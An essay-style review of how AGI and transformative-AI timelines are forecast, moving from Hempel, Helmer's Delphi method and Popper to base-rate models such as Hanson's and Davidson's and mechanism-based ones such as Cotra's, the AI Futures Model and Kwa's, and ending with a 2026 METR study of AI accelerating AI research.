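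At RAND, Helmer worked with Nicholas Rescher, a former student of Hempel's. In *H2O*, Rescher recalls that Hempel handed him a copy of the 1948 paper. It impressed him greatly, but he doubted the symmetry thesis from the start. Helmer's objection was more practical, since RAND's military theorists and economists needed forecasts on questions where formal logic was little help.

Helmer and Rescher (1959), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, accepted that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure in the exact sciences, but denied this for the inexact sciences. In RAND's reissue of the paper, Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960) class engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact.

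Aligica and Herritt (2009), in *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, reduce Helmer's position to four theses. Social scientists can use "quasi-laws", meaning loose generalisations, as physicists use laws of nature. A prediction does not have to be a strict deduction. The conditions for a good explanation differ from those for a good prediction. And forecasters need the local, personal and often unspoken knowledge of experts.

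The theses support each other. If a prediction only has to be reliable, and need not be deduced from laws, an expert's hunch can be used before anyone has stated the laws behind it. The remaining problem is how to collect such judgements. Helmer and Rescher proposed to do this systematically, and to supplement the judgements with simulations and operational games.

Hempel wrote that a garage mechanic or a physician may be remarkably good at finding the cause of a problem without being able to state any law, but that claims about causes still need support from similar cases. To show that a treatment caused a patient's recovery, for example, doctors need similar results in similar patients, because otherwise the recovery could be a coincidence. The mechanic has repaired many cars and found out each time whether the diagnosis was right. No AI expert has had such practice with transformative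 AI, so Helmer's case for expert judgement is weakest for events that nobody has seen before.

Helmer's best-known contribution was the *Delphi method*, which he developed with colleagues. He and Norman Dalkey first used a rudimentary form in the early 1950s to estimate bombing requirements, before the paper that gave the method a theory. In the mature version, as Rescher describes it, the experts never meet. An organiser sends each of them a questionnaire about future events, such as the year in which the life expectancy of American women at birth will reach 85. The organiser then summarises the answers as averages and quartiles, adds anonymous comments, and returns everything to the panel. The experts revise their estimates and give reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the rest. After further rounds, the estimates should be closer together.

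The procedure keeps a senior or talkative member from dominating the discussion. But as Rescher says, the feedback itself pushes people towards consensus, and organisers can push harder by discarding extreme answers. The narrow range at the end is therefore poor evidence that the experts know the answer, because some may have moved towards the middle.

Helmer and Theodore Gordon used Delphi for a long-range forecasting study in 1964, and the method spread beyond RAND after 1966. Delphi does not settle whether to forecast from base rates or by reasoning about the single case, since one panel member may be thinking about past technologies while another is thinking about computer chips. Nor does any survey that asks AI experts only for a date.

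### Predicting the wheel

Popper, who agreed with Hempel that explanations need laws, thought that one kind of prediction was impossible for everyone, experts included. An article on Mises Wire sets out the argument, which comes from his book *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational methods how human knowledge will grow.
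3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Popper justified this step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example that a person in 1957 who had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would already have made the discovery.

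The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre attended Popper's lectures, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, and later illustrated the argument with an example in *After Virtue*. Somebody in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that anyone who can describe the wheel has already invented it, so its invention is no longer in the future.

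This argument works against predicting the wheel because the forecaster has to describe the design. If it worked against every invention, all forecasts of AGI would be nonsense. But the same person could have predicted that within ten years somebody would find a way for one man to move a load that then took six. The companion would have had a clear way to test that prediction without learning how to build anything. It might have come true through a wheel, a sledge or a tame ox.

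Definitions of AGI are of this second sort. The Forecasting Research Institute's version sets a standard of performance and cost but doesn't specify how the product works, so anyone can understand it and estimate a date without being able to build the product. The definition of transformative AI specifies even less about design, because it mentions only the effect on society. Helmer's question had the same form, because a panel can estimate when American women's life expectancy will reach 85 without describing the medicines that will raise it.

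A date for AGI does predict the growth of knowledge, as a defender of Popper could point out, because it implies that somebody will know how to build AGI by then. The second step of Popper's argument, taken literally, rules out such a prediction, but his reason for that step does not. We can know that someone will have found a solution by a certain date without knowing the solution, and only knowing the solution would make the discovery happen early.

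Popper's argument still limits what forecasters can do. If AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, no mechanism-based model can include those ideas among its causes, and forecasters can only estimate from past discoveries how often ideas of that importance turn up. If AGI needs only more computing power and more work on existing methods, the argument hardly applies. Epoch AI traced most of the gap between its five models to much the same disagreement about whether AGI needs new ideas. The argument is stronger against forecasts of what happens after AGI arrives, because the consequences may depend on design details that nobody can describe yet.

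### Where the comparison with history breaks down

Base rates do not correspond to Hempel's view, although both rely on general information, and unique-case reasoning does not correspond to the views of Dray and Scriven.

A base rate counts outcomes in a limited set of cases, but Hempel insisted that a law, even a statistical one, covers possible cases as well as actual ones. He wrote a simple statistical law as *p*(*G*, *F*) = *r*, which means that in the long run a proportion *r* of the events of kind *F* are also of kind *G*. If a four-sided die is perfectly regular, each side has a probability of one quarter, even if somebody destroys the die before anyone throws it. By themselves, Flyvbjerg's rail figures are only a record of what certain projects cost, much like the observation in the school board example that certain men were bald.

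A forecaster needs a further step to get from such a count to a new case, and Hempel described two accounts of that step without choosing between them. On Carnap's theory, the sample gives the prediction a certain probability by logic alone, without any law. On other theories, the forecaster has to assume that the new case is like a random draw from the same population as the old ones, and this assumption, fully spelled out, is a statistical law.

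Few people would object to treating one more British tram line as a draw from the population of British rail projects. The two sides disagree mostly about whether AI can be treated the same way, as a draw from the population of new technologies or of research programmes. A critic who calls AI a special case is denying that it belongs to such a population, so a larger sample of past technologies would not answer the objection.

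Mechanism-based models combine smaller regularities, as Hempel's radiator explanation did. Hempel's account of the physicist Evangelista Torricelli shows how this can produce predictions. Pumps could not raise water more than about 34 feet, and Torricelli's explanation was that the weight of the air pushes the water up. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support a column of mercury 34/14 feet high, or a little under two and a half feet, and it did. The explanation also implied that the column would be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air above. This prediction did not require a reference class of earlier barometers on mountains. A few years later Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law carried a mercury barometer up the Puy de Dôme in France, and the readings agreed with the prediction.

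Mechanism-based forecasters of AI would like to match this result, but the regularities they rely on are much less secure than the laws of fluids. Investment in AI has grown because investors chose to spend more, and they could choose differently. Hempel noted that even astronomers need assumptions about the future, such as that no unexpected comet will collide with Mars. Astronomers can usually neglect that risk, but an AI forecaster assumes much more by supposing that funding, chip supplies and government policy will stay favourable for twenty years.

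Dray and Scriven's position applies only partly to forecasting. Scriven's investigators could identify the actual cause of a bridge's collapse because it had already happened, whereas forecasters have to reason before the event. Dray's point about judgement still applies, because someone has to weigh causes that have never occurred together before. Helmer wanted experts for much the same purpose.

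Trend extrapolation is closest to the gunners' rule, though it has no obvious counterpart among the historians. Unlike the gunners' rule, it goes beyond past experience. Gunners who had tried every elevation up to 40 degrees would have seen the range increase each time. If they had extended the trend, they would have expected a cannon at 60 degrees to shoot farther still, but in Galileo's theory it shoots only as far as a cannon at 30.

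## The case for base rates

Detailed stories about the future tend to persuade people more than the evidence warrants, because adding a detail often makes a story more convincing but can't make it more likely to come true. Suppose that one route to transformative AI has five steps, such as chips getting cheaper and investors continuing to buy them, and that each step has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance of all five happening is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Transformative AI could still be likely, since it could arrive by other routes.

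Base-rate forecasters add that people have often expected a new technology to change everything, and have usually been wrong. The economist Robin Hanson notes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that the world economy grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and that no single technology affected growth much, even those that changed daily life, such as computers and plastics. According to Hanson, even fire and writing did not change the growth rates of their eras.

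That evidence is about technologies, though, not the claims people made for them. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) suggested, as future research, listing technologies that seemed wildly ambitious when people predicted them between about 1850 and 1920, and checking what share came true.

### Comparison first

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has the best evidence that starting from comparable cases helps. *Superforecasting*, his book with Dan Gardner, recommends, as Kahneman does, beginning with the base rate and then adjusting it. In an example that Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes, a superforecaster guessing whether a particular family owns a pet first looks up the share of American households that have one, about 62%.

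The book applies the rule to events that seem to have no precedent, such as the hunt for the warlord Joseph Kony or Greece's standoff with its creditors. Tetlock and Gardner write that "uniqueness is a matter of degree", in a passage quoted by Farnam Street. Hempel's reply to the historians was similar, but Tetlock was able to test whether classifying an event helps anyone predict it.

The tests were forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2010. In one question, forecasters had to predict whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One forecaster reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017.

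Early evidence that comparison classes help forecasters came from the forecasters' own reports. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* says that trained forecasters recorded which parts of their training they had used for each prediction, and that "comparison classes" was the part most notably associated with accuracy. But people often describe their own reasoning inaccurately. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), including Tetlock, instead studied the rationales forecasters had written. They trained a program on 200 of these, half of which used a comparison class, and then applied it to tens of thousands more.

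In the tournaments of 2010 to 2015, forecasters' use of comparison classes correlated with their accuracy at 0.32, more strongly than any other feature of their writing. Among paid online workers in 2019, the correlation was only 0.18, slightly weaker than the one for weighing opposing views. Even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between forecasters, and it may arise simply because good forecasters tend to look up base rates. Experiments provide limited evidence that using base rates improves accuracy. Forecasters randomly assigned to training became more accurate, but the training also taught them to average several predictions and to avoid overconfidence.

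A larger difficulty is that the questions were nothing like a forecast of transformative AI. They lasted from a few weeks to a little over a year, and only 15 of the 399 questions in the 2019 tournament concerned technology, including ones about a nuclear accident and a telecoms deal. Karvetski and colleagues also concede that insight into an unusual leader will sometimes predict better than a crude reference class of dissimilar cases. Their results are a good reason to look for a reference class before thinking about the details of AI, but they don't show which class to use.

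### Hunting, farming, industry

Hanson's reference class is the set of times when the growth rate of the whole world economy changed. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits estimates of world output over the last two million years with a few long periods, or modes, in which output doubles at regular intervals. Three modes were enough to fit the data with an average error of 1.7%.

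| Mode | Output doubles every | Began to dominate | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The last row looks odd because in this model the shift from farming to industry was still going on in 2000, when output was actually doubling about every 15 years. A simpler version of the model has an industrial doubling time of 15 years. Hanson used that figure in IEEE Spectrum, where he wrote that growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 60 times faster with industry.

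A jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's range is shorter, from a week to a month, which fits a starting doubling time of 6.3 years better than one of 15.

To date the next transition, Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last for about as many doublings as earlier modes did. Based on hunting and farming, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. He also treated the evolution of larger animal brains as an earlier mode, which lasted for 16 doublings and gives a date of 2072. Another way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

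None of these figures is about AI, which Hanson brings in with a separate, causal argument. An improvement to one small sector can't speed up the whole economy much, but about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a machine that could replace human labour would affect nearly everything. Hanson uses base rates to predict the date and size of the next transition, but not its cause.

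Hanson's history of economic growth is a good answer to people who dismiss transformative AI because its effects sound absurd. To a farmer in 1700, an economy that doubles every 15 years would have sounded as absurd as one that doubles every month sounds now. The history is much weaker evidence about dates, because it rests on two transitions, or three if brain growth is counted. Hanson checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The simpler one implied that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode version, which he preferred, implied only 22-fold, mainly because it put the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that his estimates of timing, which AI forecasters need most, were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

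The same data can also be read without dividing growth into separate modes. Open Philanthropy published an analysis in which growth sped up more or less continuously as the economy got bigger. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth slowed long before that date. A researcher who had built a model of long-run growth, commenting on the EA Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, thought the data so bad that elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight than "hand-wavy verbal debate".

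In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* makes the similarly modest argument that another acceleration deserves some probability, because growth has sped up greatly before and nobody fully understands why. This seems right, and it is enough to reject a forecast of zero.

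### From sunrises to AGI

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said he would like to see concrete outside-view models of why AI might come soon. Davidson's report is the fullest attempt at an outside-view model of when it will come. It forecasts AGI, which Davidson defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at the same cost or less.

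He asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began at a meeting at Dartmouth. Once a year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI. He then asks what this person should believe about the years ahead.

The simplest answer uses a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a puzzle about sunrises. If all you know is that the sun has risen on each of *k* days, the rule gives a chance of (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) that it will rise tomorrow. You reason as if you had seen one extra sunrise and one extra day without a sunrise before you began to count. For AI, each year is a trial, and AGI would be a success. After 64 failures, from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of failure in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, which leaves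 about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this was much too high, because the same rule implies that the scientists at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Anyone who knows how research usually goes would have given lower odds. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

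His remedy was to replace Laplace's one-half with a smaller *first-trial probability*, 1/*N*. In terms of imaginary observations, this means starting with one "virtual success" and *N* − 1 virtual failures. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next one is 1/(*N* + *n*). When you multiply the chances of failure over *m* further years, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success is

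*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2, which gives 16/81, or 20%. Davidson's central choice is *N* = 300, which gives 16/379, or 4.2%.

A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies that, as of 1956, AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within 100 years and a 50% chance within 299. Given such low initial odds, the failures since then are unsurprising, so they lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson uses this to argue against the common claim that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed for decades. In his model, anyone who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have believed from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

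The other settings matter less. Assuming half a virtual success instead of a whole one makes the forecaster learn faster from failure and lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%. Starting the count in 2000, when computers as powerful as a brain first became affordable, raises it to 4.8%. A sceptic could start the count in 5000 BC, arguing that people have wanted to automate their work since then. Davidson got about 3% from that start date when he weighted each year by population, economic growth or technical progress, to account for how slowly technology changed in ancient times. Counting every year equally gives 0.22%.

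### Where 1 in 300 comes from

To choose a value for *N*, Davidson used four reference classes.

| Reference class | Davidson's evidence | First-trial probability | How informative he thought it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years | above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most |
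| Technologies with very large effects that some field was trying to build in 2020 | About 10 under way, of which he expected fewer than 0.5 to arrive in ten years | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two such events in history | below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | How long mathematicians took to settle them, before AI began to prove some | about 1/170 | Least |

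Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report, stresses that the result depends heavily on the choice of classes. For example, the class Davidson trusted most has a median of 75 years. Taken at face value, that means even odds after 75 years, or a first-trial probability of 1/76, and the formula then gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's cautious estimate is about a quarter of that, partly because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed and partly because AGI may be harder than anything on the list. Both are good reasons to lower the figure, but neither determines by how much.

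The class of technologies under way in 2020 provides a check on Davidson's method. If the method gave high odds to ten enormous breakthroughs at once, something would be wrong with it. A critic could also ask whether it would give decent odds to the philosopher's stone. Davidson replied that the inputs would be very different, because no serious field is looking for the stone, people began trying to turn lead into gold very long ago, and a forecaster should start with a high probability that it is impossible.

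The base rate for technologies that transformed society depends heavily on how one counts the years. If all years are treated alike, two transformations in about 10,000 years make one every 5,000 years. Davidson instead assumed that the chance of a transformation in any year is proportional to the technical progress made in it. Because progress has been much faster in recent centuries, his limit on the annual chance is 1/130.

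He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which corresponds to 1.5% to 9% by 2036. He considered all four arguments "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in the 1960s. Davidson's second version of the model therefore counts each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. He assumed that the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field.

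The 64 years of failure then count as about 159, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The same formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, nearly double the calendar-year result. Faster research adds both past failures and future chances, but with *N* as large as 300 the added chances matter more.

In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. That amount had been rising very quickly, so many trials would occur before 2036, and Davidson's central estimate was 15%. This estimate does not rely on base rates alone. Davidson got roughly 10% without any assumptions about the brain, and reached 15% by also considering how much computation a human brain performs in 30 years, or how much evolution needed to produce one. He admitted that this departed somewhat from the spirit of the report.

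For the overall forecast, he gave 30% of the weight to each version and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built, then adjusted those weights for the failures up to 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. A pessimistic set of choices, with *N* = 1000 and no weight on computation, gave 1%. The most favourable set, with *N* = 100 and most of the weight on a count starting in 2000, gave 18%.

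### The same calculation in 2026

Six years later, a forecaster using the calendar-year version counts 70 failures and has 10 years left before 2036. With *N* = 300, the chance of AGI by then is 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2%. The denominator hasn't changed, because the six years have moved from the years left to the failures. The chance therefore falls in proportion to the time left, whatever *N* is, and Laplace's 20% becomes 12%. The researcher version drops from 8% to 5% if the field has kept growing at 11%.

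The only fact about AI that the calendar-year calculation uses is that AGI has not arrived, so six years of stagnation would have lowered the figure by exactly as much as six years of rapid progress did. This is a serious defect in a practical forecast. Davidson knew that his model left out how close AI was to AGI, but in 2021 he thought this made its near-term figures too high, because AI systems were then far from AGI. He suggested that readers who could rule out AGI before 2025 should count the years until then as failures in advance, which cut his overall 8% to 4.6%. By 2026, the omission probably makes the figures too low.

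Davidson answers that the result is a *prior*, a probability to hold before looking at the rest of the evidence. The person in isolation should start with it on the day they come out, then revise it as they read about what AI can do. He listed expert surveys, economic trends and Cotra's biological anchors model among the evidence that might change their estimate. He also said that a prior of this kind isn't useful when the evidence it leaves out is reliable and informative enough. For example, a forecaster doesn't need base rates to predict when an iPhone will be released if Apple has already announced the date.

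This is a fair defence of the model, but it concedes a lot. A forecaster who uses Davidson's method properly can't just quote 2.6% as the chance of AGI by 2036, but must also decide how far six years of progress should raise that number. Most of an AI forecast made in 2026 depends on that decision.

A more basic objection is that the starting probability is meaningless. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* accepted treating AI research as a series of attempts, but not giving every attempt the same chance of success. The commenter called the model "useless", arguing that AI research had no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability.

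The complaint about equal chances is correct, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957, but accounting for it changes the estimate less than one might expect. Davidson tried versions in which researchers have to complete several separate tasks to build AGI. He kept the chance of success in the first century the same, and the estimate rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and to 6.9% with a hundred.

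Davidson can also do without the idea of a first trial. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 25% chance of AGI within a century of starting, and somebody at Dartmouth could have understood that claim and bet on it. It is harder to know whether 25% was about right. Tetlock's forecasters answered hundreds of questions and found out how they had done, but when Davidson published his report, nobody had tried his method on other technologies. He wanted to apply it to the things that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, to see whether its probabilities would have matched what happened.

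## The case for reasoning from mechanisms

Davidson's calendar-year model contains nothing about how AI research works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the risks from AI, objected to forecasts of this kind in a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias with Hanson, who argued from his history of growth modes. Yudkowsky agreed that past cases predict well when the same kinds of cause operate each time. Students finish their theses late for much the same reasons every year, so last year's students are a better guide than this year's plans. But if something new starts to drive events, the past record doesn't include its effects.

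Yudkowsky imagined two observers who have watched life evolve on Earth but know nothing about intelligence. When the first humans appear, one observer points out that, on all past evidence, a complex new design takes a vast number of generations. That base rate was sound until humans began inventing complex designs much faster than evolution had produced them.

Yudkowsky expected AI that improves AI to be another such cause. Engineers have spent decades making computers faster, but their own brains have stayed much the same. An AI doing this work would improve the researcher as well as the product. He had published the simplest version of the idea in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AIs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the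 one after that six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed would grow without limit within four years.

The four-year figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the sum assumes that research never gets harder and that only the researchers' thinking speed limits its pace. Most later arguments about self-improving AI concern one of those assumptions.

Hanson answered that farming and industry had been new causes too, and that each had sped up its own growth, since a bigger economy could support more people to improve it. He also wanted forecasters to show that a general idea worked on many familiar cases before applying it to a distant one. This was a reasonable demand, but Yudkowsky could not meet it in 2008 because nobody had tested his idea of self-improvement that way. He called his own approach a "weak" inside view, because he thought that knowing the causes could show roughly what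 would happen but not when. His argument is a reason to distrust a base rate, but forecasters who wanted a date still had to find something to measure.

### From brains to benchmarks

In the biological anchors model of 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how many calculations a human brain performs per second, and from that how much computation it would take to train a machine with similar abilities. The lowest estimate was the computation one brain performs while a person grows up. The highest, about 10^17 times as much, was the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Cotra then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how fast chips would get cheaper and how much a developer would spend. Cotra's median estimate for when someone could afford to train transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly because AI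 that could automate AI research now seemed enough to bring about transformative AI.

In 2021, Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach of forecasting AGI from comparisons with the brain. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Evolution and engineering reach intelligence by different routes, so how much of a resource one needs is a poor guide to how much the other will need. He also had a precedent in the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used brain comparisons in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. Yudkowsky could consistently believe that new causes would determine when AGI arrived while doubting that anyone had measured them.

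In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project judged the brain-based forecasts more favorably. It thought that Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg had done well compared with what their contemporaries would have said, since by about 2000 Kurzweil and Legg were already predicting AGI in the late 2020s. But it no longer needed to reason from the brain, because by 2025 forecasters could measure what AI systems did and extrapolate from that.

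### How the AI Futures Model works

The model forecasts when AI will take over AI research and how the pace of research will change as it does. It has five main milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all the programmers at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete |
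| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The fourth is close to AGI but has a higher standard. The model is mainly about research, and the group says it translates research ability into general ability only very roughly.

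To track progress, the model uses *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company has four times as many chips as before and its new methods need only a third of the computation, its effective compute has risen twelvefold. Automation feeds back into progress through a loop:

1. As effective compute rises, AIs can do a larger share of the coding.
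2. Faster coding lets the company set up experiments sooner. The benefit is limited, because a hundred coders working side by side are worth only about one coder working ten times as fast, and every experiment also needs chips.
3. AIs also improve at *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. AIs replace the weakest researchers first, so this makes little difference until they approach the best.
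4. Taste multiplied by the flow of experiments gives the total research effort, which makes the software more efficient, though each gain is harder than the last.
5. More efficient software raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

Whether this loop produces an explosion depends mostly on taste. Once AIs do all the coding, more coding adds little, because the supply of chips limits how many experiments can run. The group therefore asks what would happen after full automation if only taste improved, while the supply of chips and the amount of coding stayed fixed. If each doubling of taste took less time than the one before, the result would be a *taste-only singularity*.

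Progress accelerates if *m*, which measures how quickly taste improves, is greater than *β*, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time effective compute doubles, taste rises by a factor of 2 to the power *m*. Each time software efficiency doubles, the effort needed for another doubling rises by a factor of 2 to the power *β*.

In the model's median case, *β* is 0.315 and *m* is 0.248. Software must become about 16 times as efficient for taste to double, since 2^(1/0.248) is about 16. By that point, improving the software at the same rate takes 16^0.315, or about 2.4, times as much research effort. But AIs with twice the taste supply only twice the effort from the same experiments, so the next doubling takes 2.4/2, or 1.2, times as long. In general, each doubling of taste takes 2^(*β*/*m* − 1) times as long as the previous one.

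A small change in this ratio makes a large difference after a few doublings. The table below assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes a year. It compares the median case with a ratio of 0.7, roughly what the group assumed in the earlier model behind *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025.

| Doubling of taste | Months at a ratio of 1.2 | Months at a ratio of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
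| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14.4 | 8.4 |
| Third | 17.3 | 5.9 |
| Fourth | 20.7 | 4.1 |
| Fifth | 24.9 | 2.9 |
| All five | 89 | 33 |

With the ratio at 0.7, the doublings would together take no more than 40 months, however many there were. This is Yudkowsky's sum with a higher ratio. The model avoids an infinite result by assuming that progress levels off near some limit to intelligence.

In December 2025, taste alone did not produce an explosion in the median case. The ratio was below 1 in 38% of the simulations, and at or below the *AI 2027* value in 17%. But the 1.2 figure leaves out the chips a real company keeps buying. A typical run still went from an automated coder to superintelligence in about five years. The least secure figure is *m*, which the group inferred from how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on other measures. That is weak evidence about how they will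 improve at choosing experiments, especially once they are better at it than any human.

### Many parameters, some of them guesses

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has defended the term "outside view" against Kokotajlo, thinks Tetlock's work should make people distrust their own long, model-heavy chains of reasoning about complex subjects. His example was an argument for early AGI that he used to hear often: AI had reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers matched the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers matched the power of a human brain, which was not far off.

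Garfinkel noticed that intelligent people had been comparing the abilities of computers to those of insects for decades. Nick Bostrom, writing in 1998, thought AI had reached insect-level intelligence in the 1970s. Moravec, writing around 1990, thought it had done so recently, and in the 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks planned to build insect-like intelligence first and work up to human intelligence. These dates conflict, which suggests that people can easily find a resemblance to insects in whatever AI can currently do. Garfinkel was using a base rate whose reference class was a kind of argument rather than a kind of technology. He added that this objection weakens as an argument becomes more explicit and rigorous, and that some people had reacted too slowly to Covid because they trusted an outside view.

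The AI Futures Model is explicit, but it has had the problems that Garfinkel would expect. With its settings at their medians, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding version of the automated coder, in January 2027. The December 2025 model predicted it in December 2031. About one year of the five-year difference came from new parameter estimates, one from slower expected growth in chips and staff, and one from including the computing power that experiments need. The other two came from lowering the estimated benefit of AI assistance before full automation. The old model had not properly allowed for research getting harder, and its code contained a bug. The AI Futures Project says these improvements to the modelling changed its forecasts more than the new evidence did.

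The group also says that only some of the parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had lowered the length of task that an automated coder must be able to complete from three years to one. He lowered it because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. This may have been good judgement, but it shows how much a forecaster's impressions can affect the output of a quantitative model.

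A defender could reply that the 33 parameters are not steps that must all succeed. A wrong value makes the date earlier or later, and some errors cancel out, whereas a single failure was enough to block the route in the previous section's five-step story. The danger is that one or two parameters matter far more than the rest. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) identifies one such parameter, which determines whether successive doublings of AI's task length get easier. Changing it could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

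Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, therefore built a version with eight parameters that doesn't use task length. In his model, AI never automates research completely, and the humans who do the remaining tasks are always the bottleneck. If AIs do half the tasks, the same staff can get through twice as much work; if they do 90%, ten times as much; and if they do 99%, a hundred times as much. Research output grows much less than proportionally with labour, because the company also needs computing power.

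Kwa's model gave a median date of late 2032 for automating 99% of AI research at current rates of progress. To push the median past 2036, Kwa had to assume both that automation responds slowly to better AI and that research gets harder quickly. This counts against the objection that the forecast depends on some obscure detail of the larger model. The result is less convincing as independent confirmation, because Kwa took his parameter values, which he calls "basically educated guesses", from other timelines models and from asking around. He also could not test the model on earlier years, because AI did so little AI research before 2025 that the effect he was modelling had barely begun.

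### A surprise in November 2026

The effect became measurable sooner than the modellers expected. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, by a small team from METR between August and October 2026. The team examined the performance of released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

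Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which fits a proportional split, since 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7. They had published their latest forecasts less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Kokotajlo had put only a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. After the METR report, everyone in the group thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

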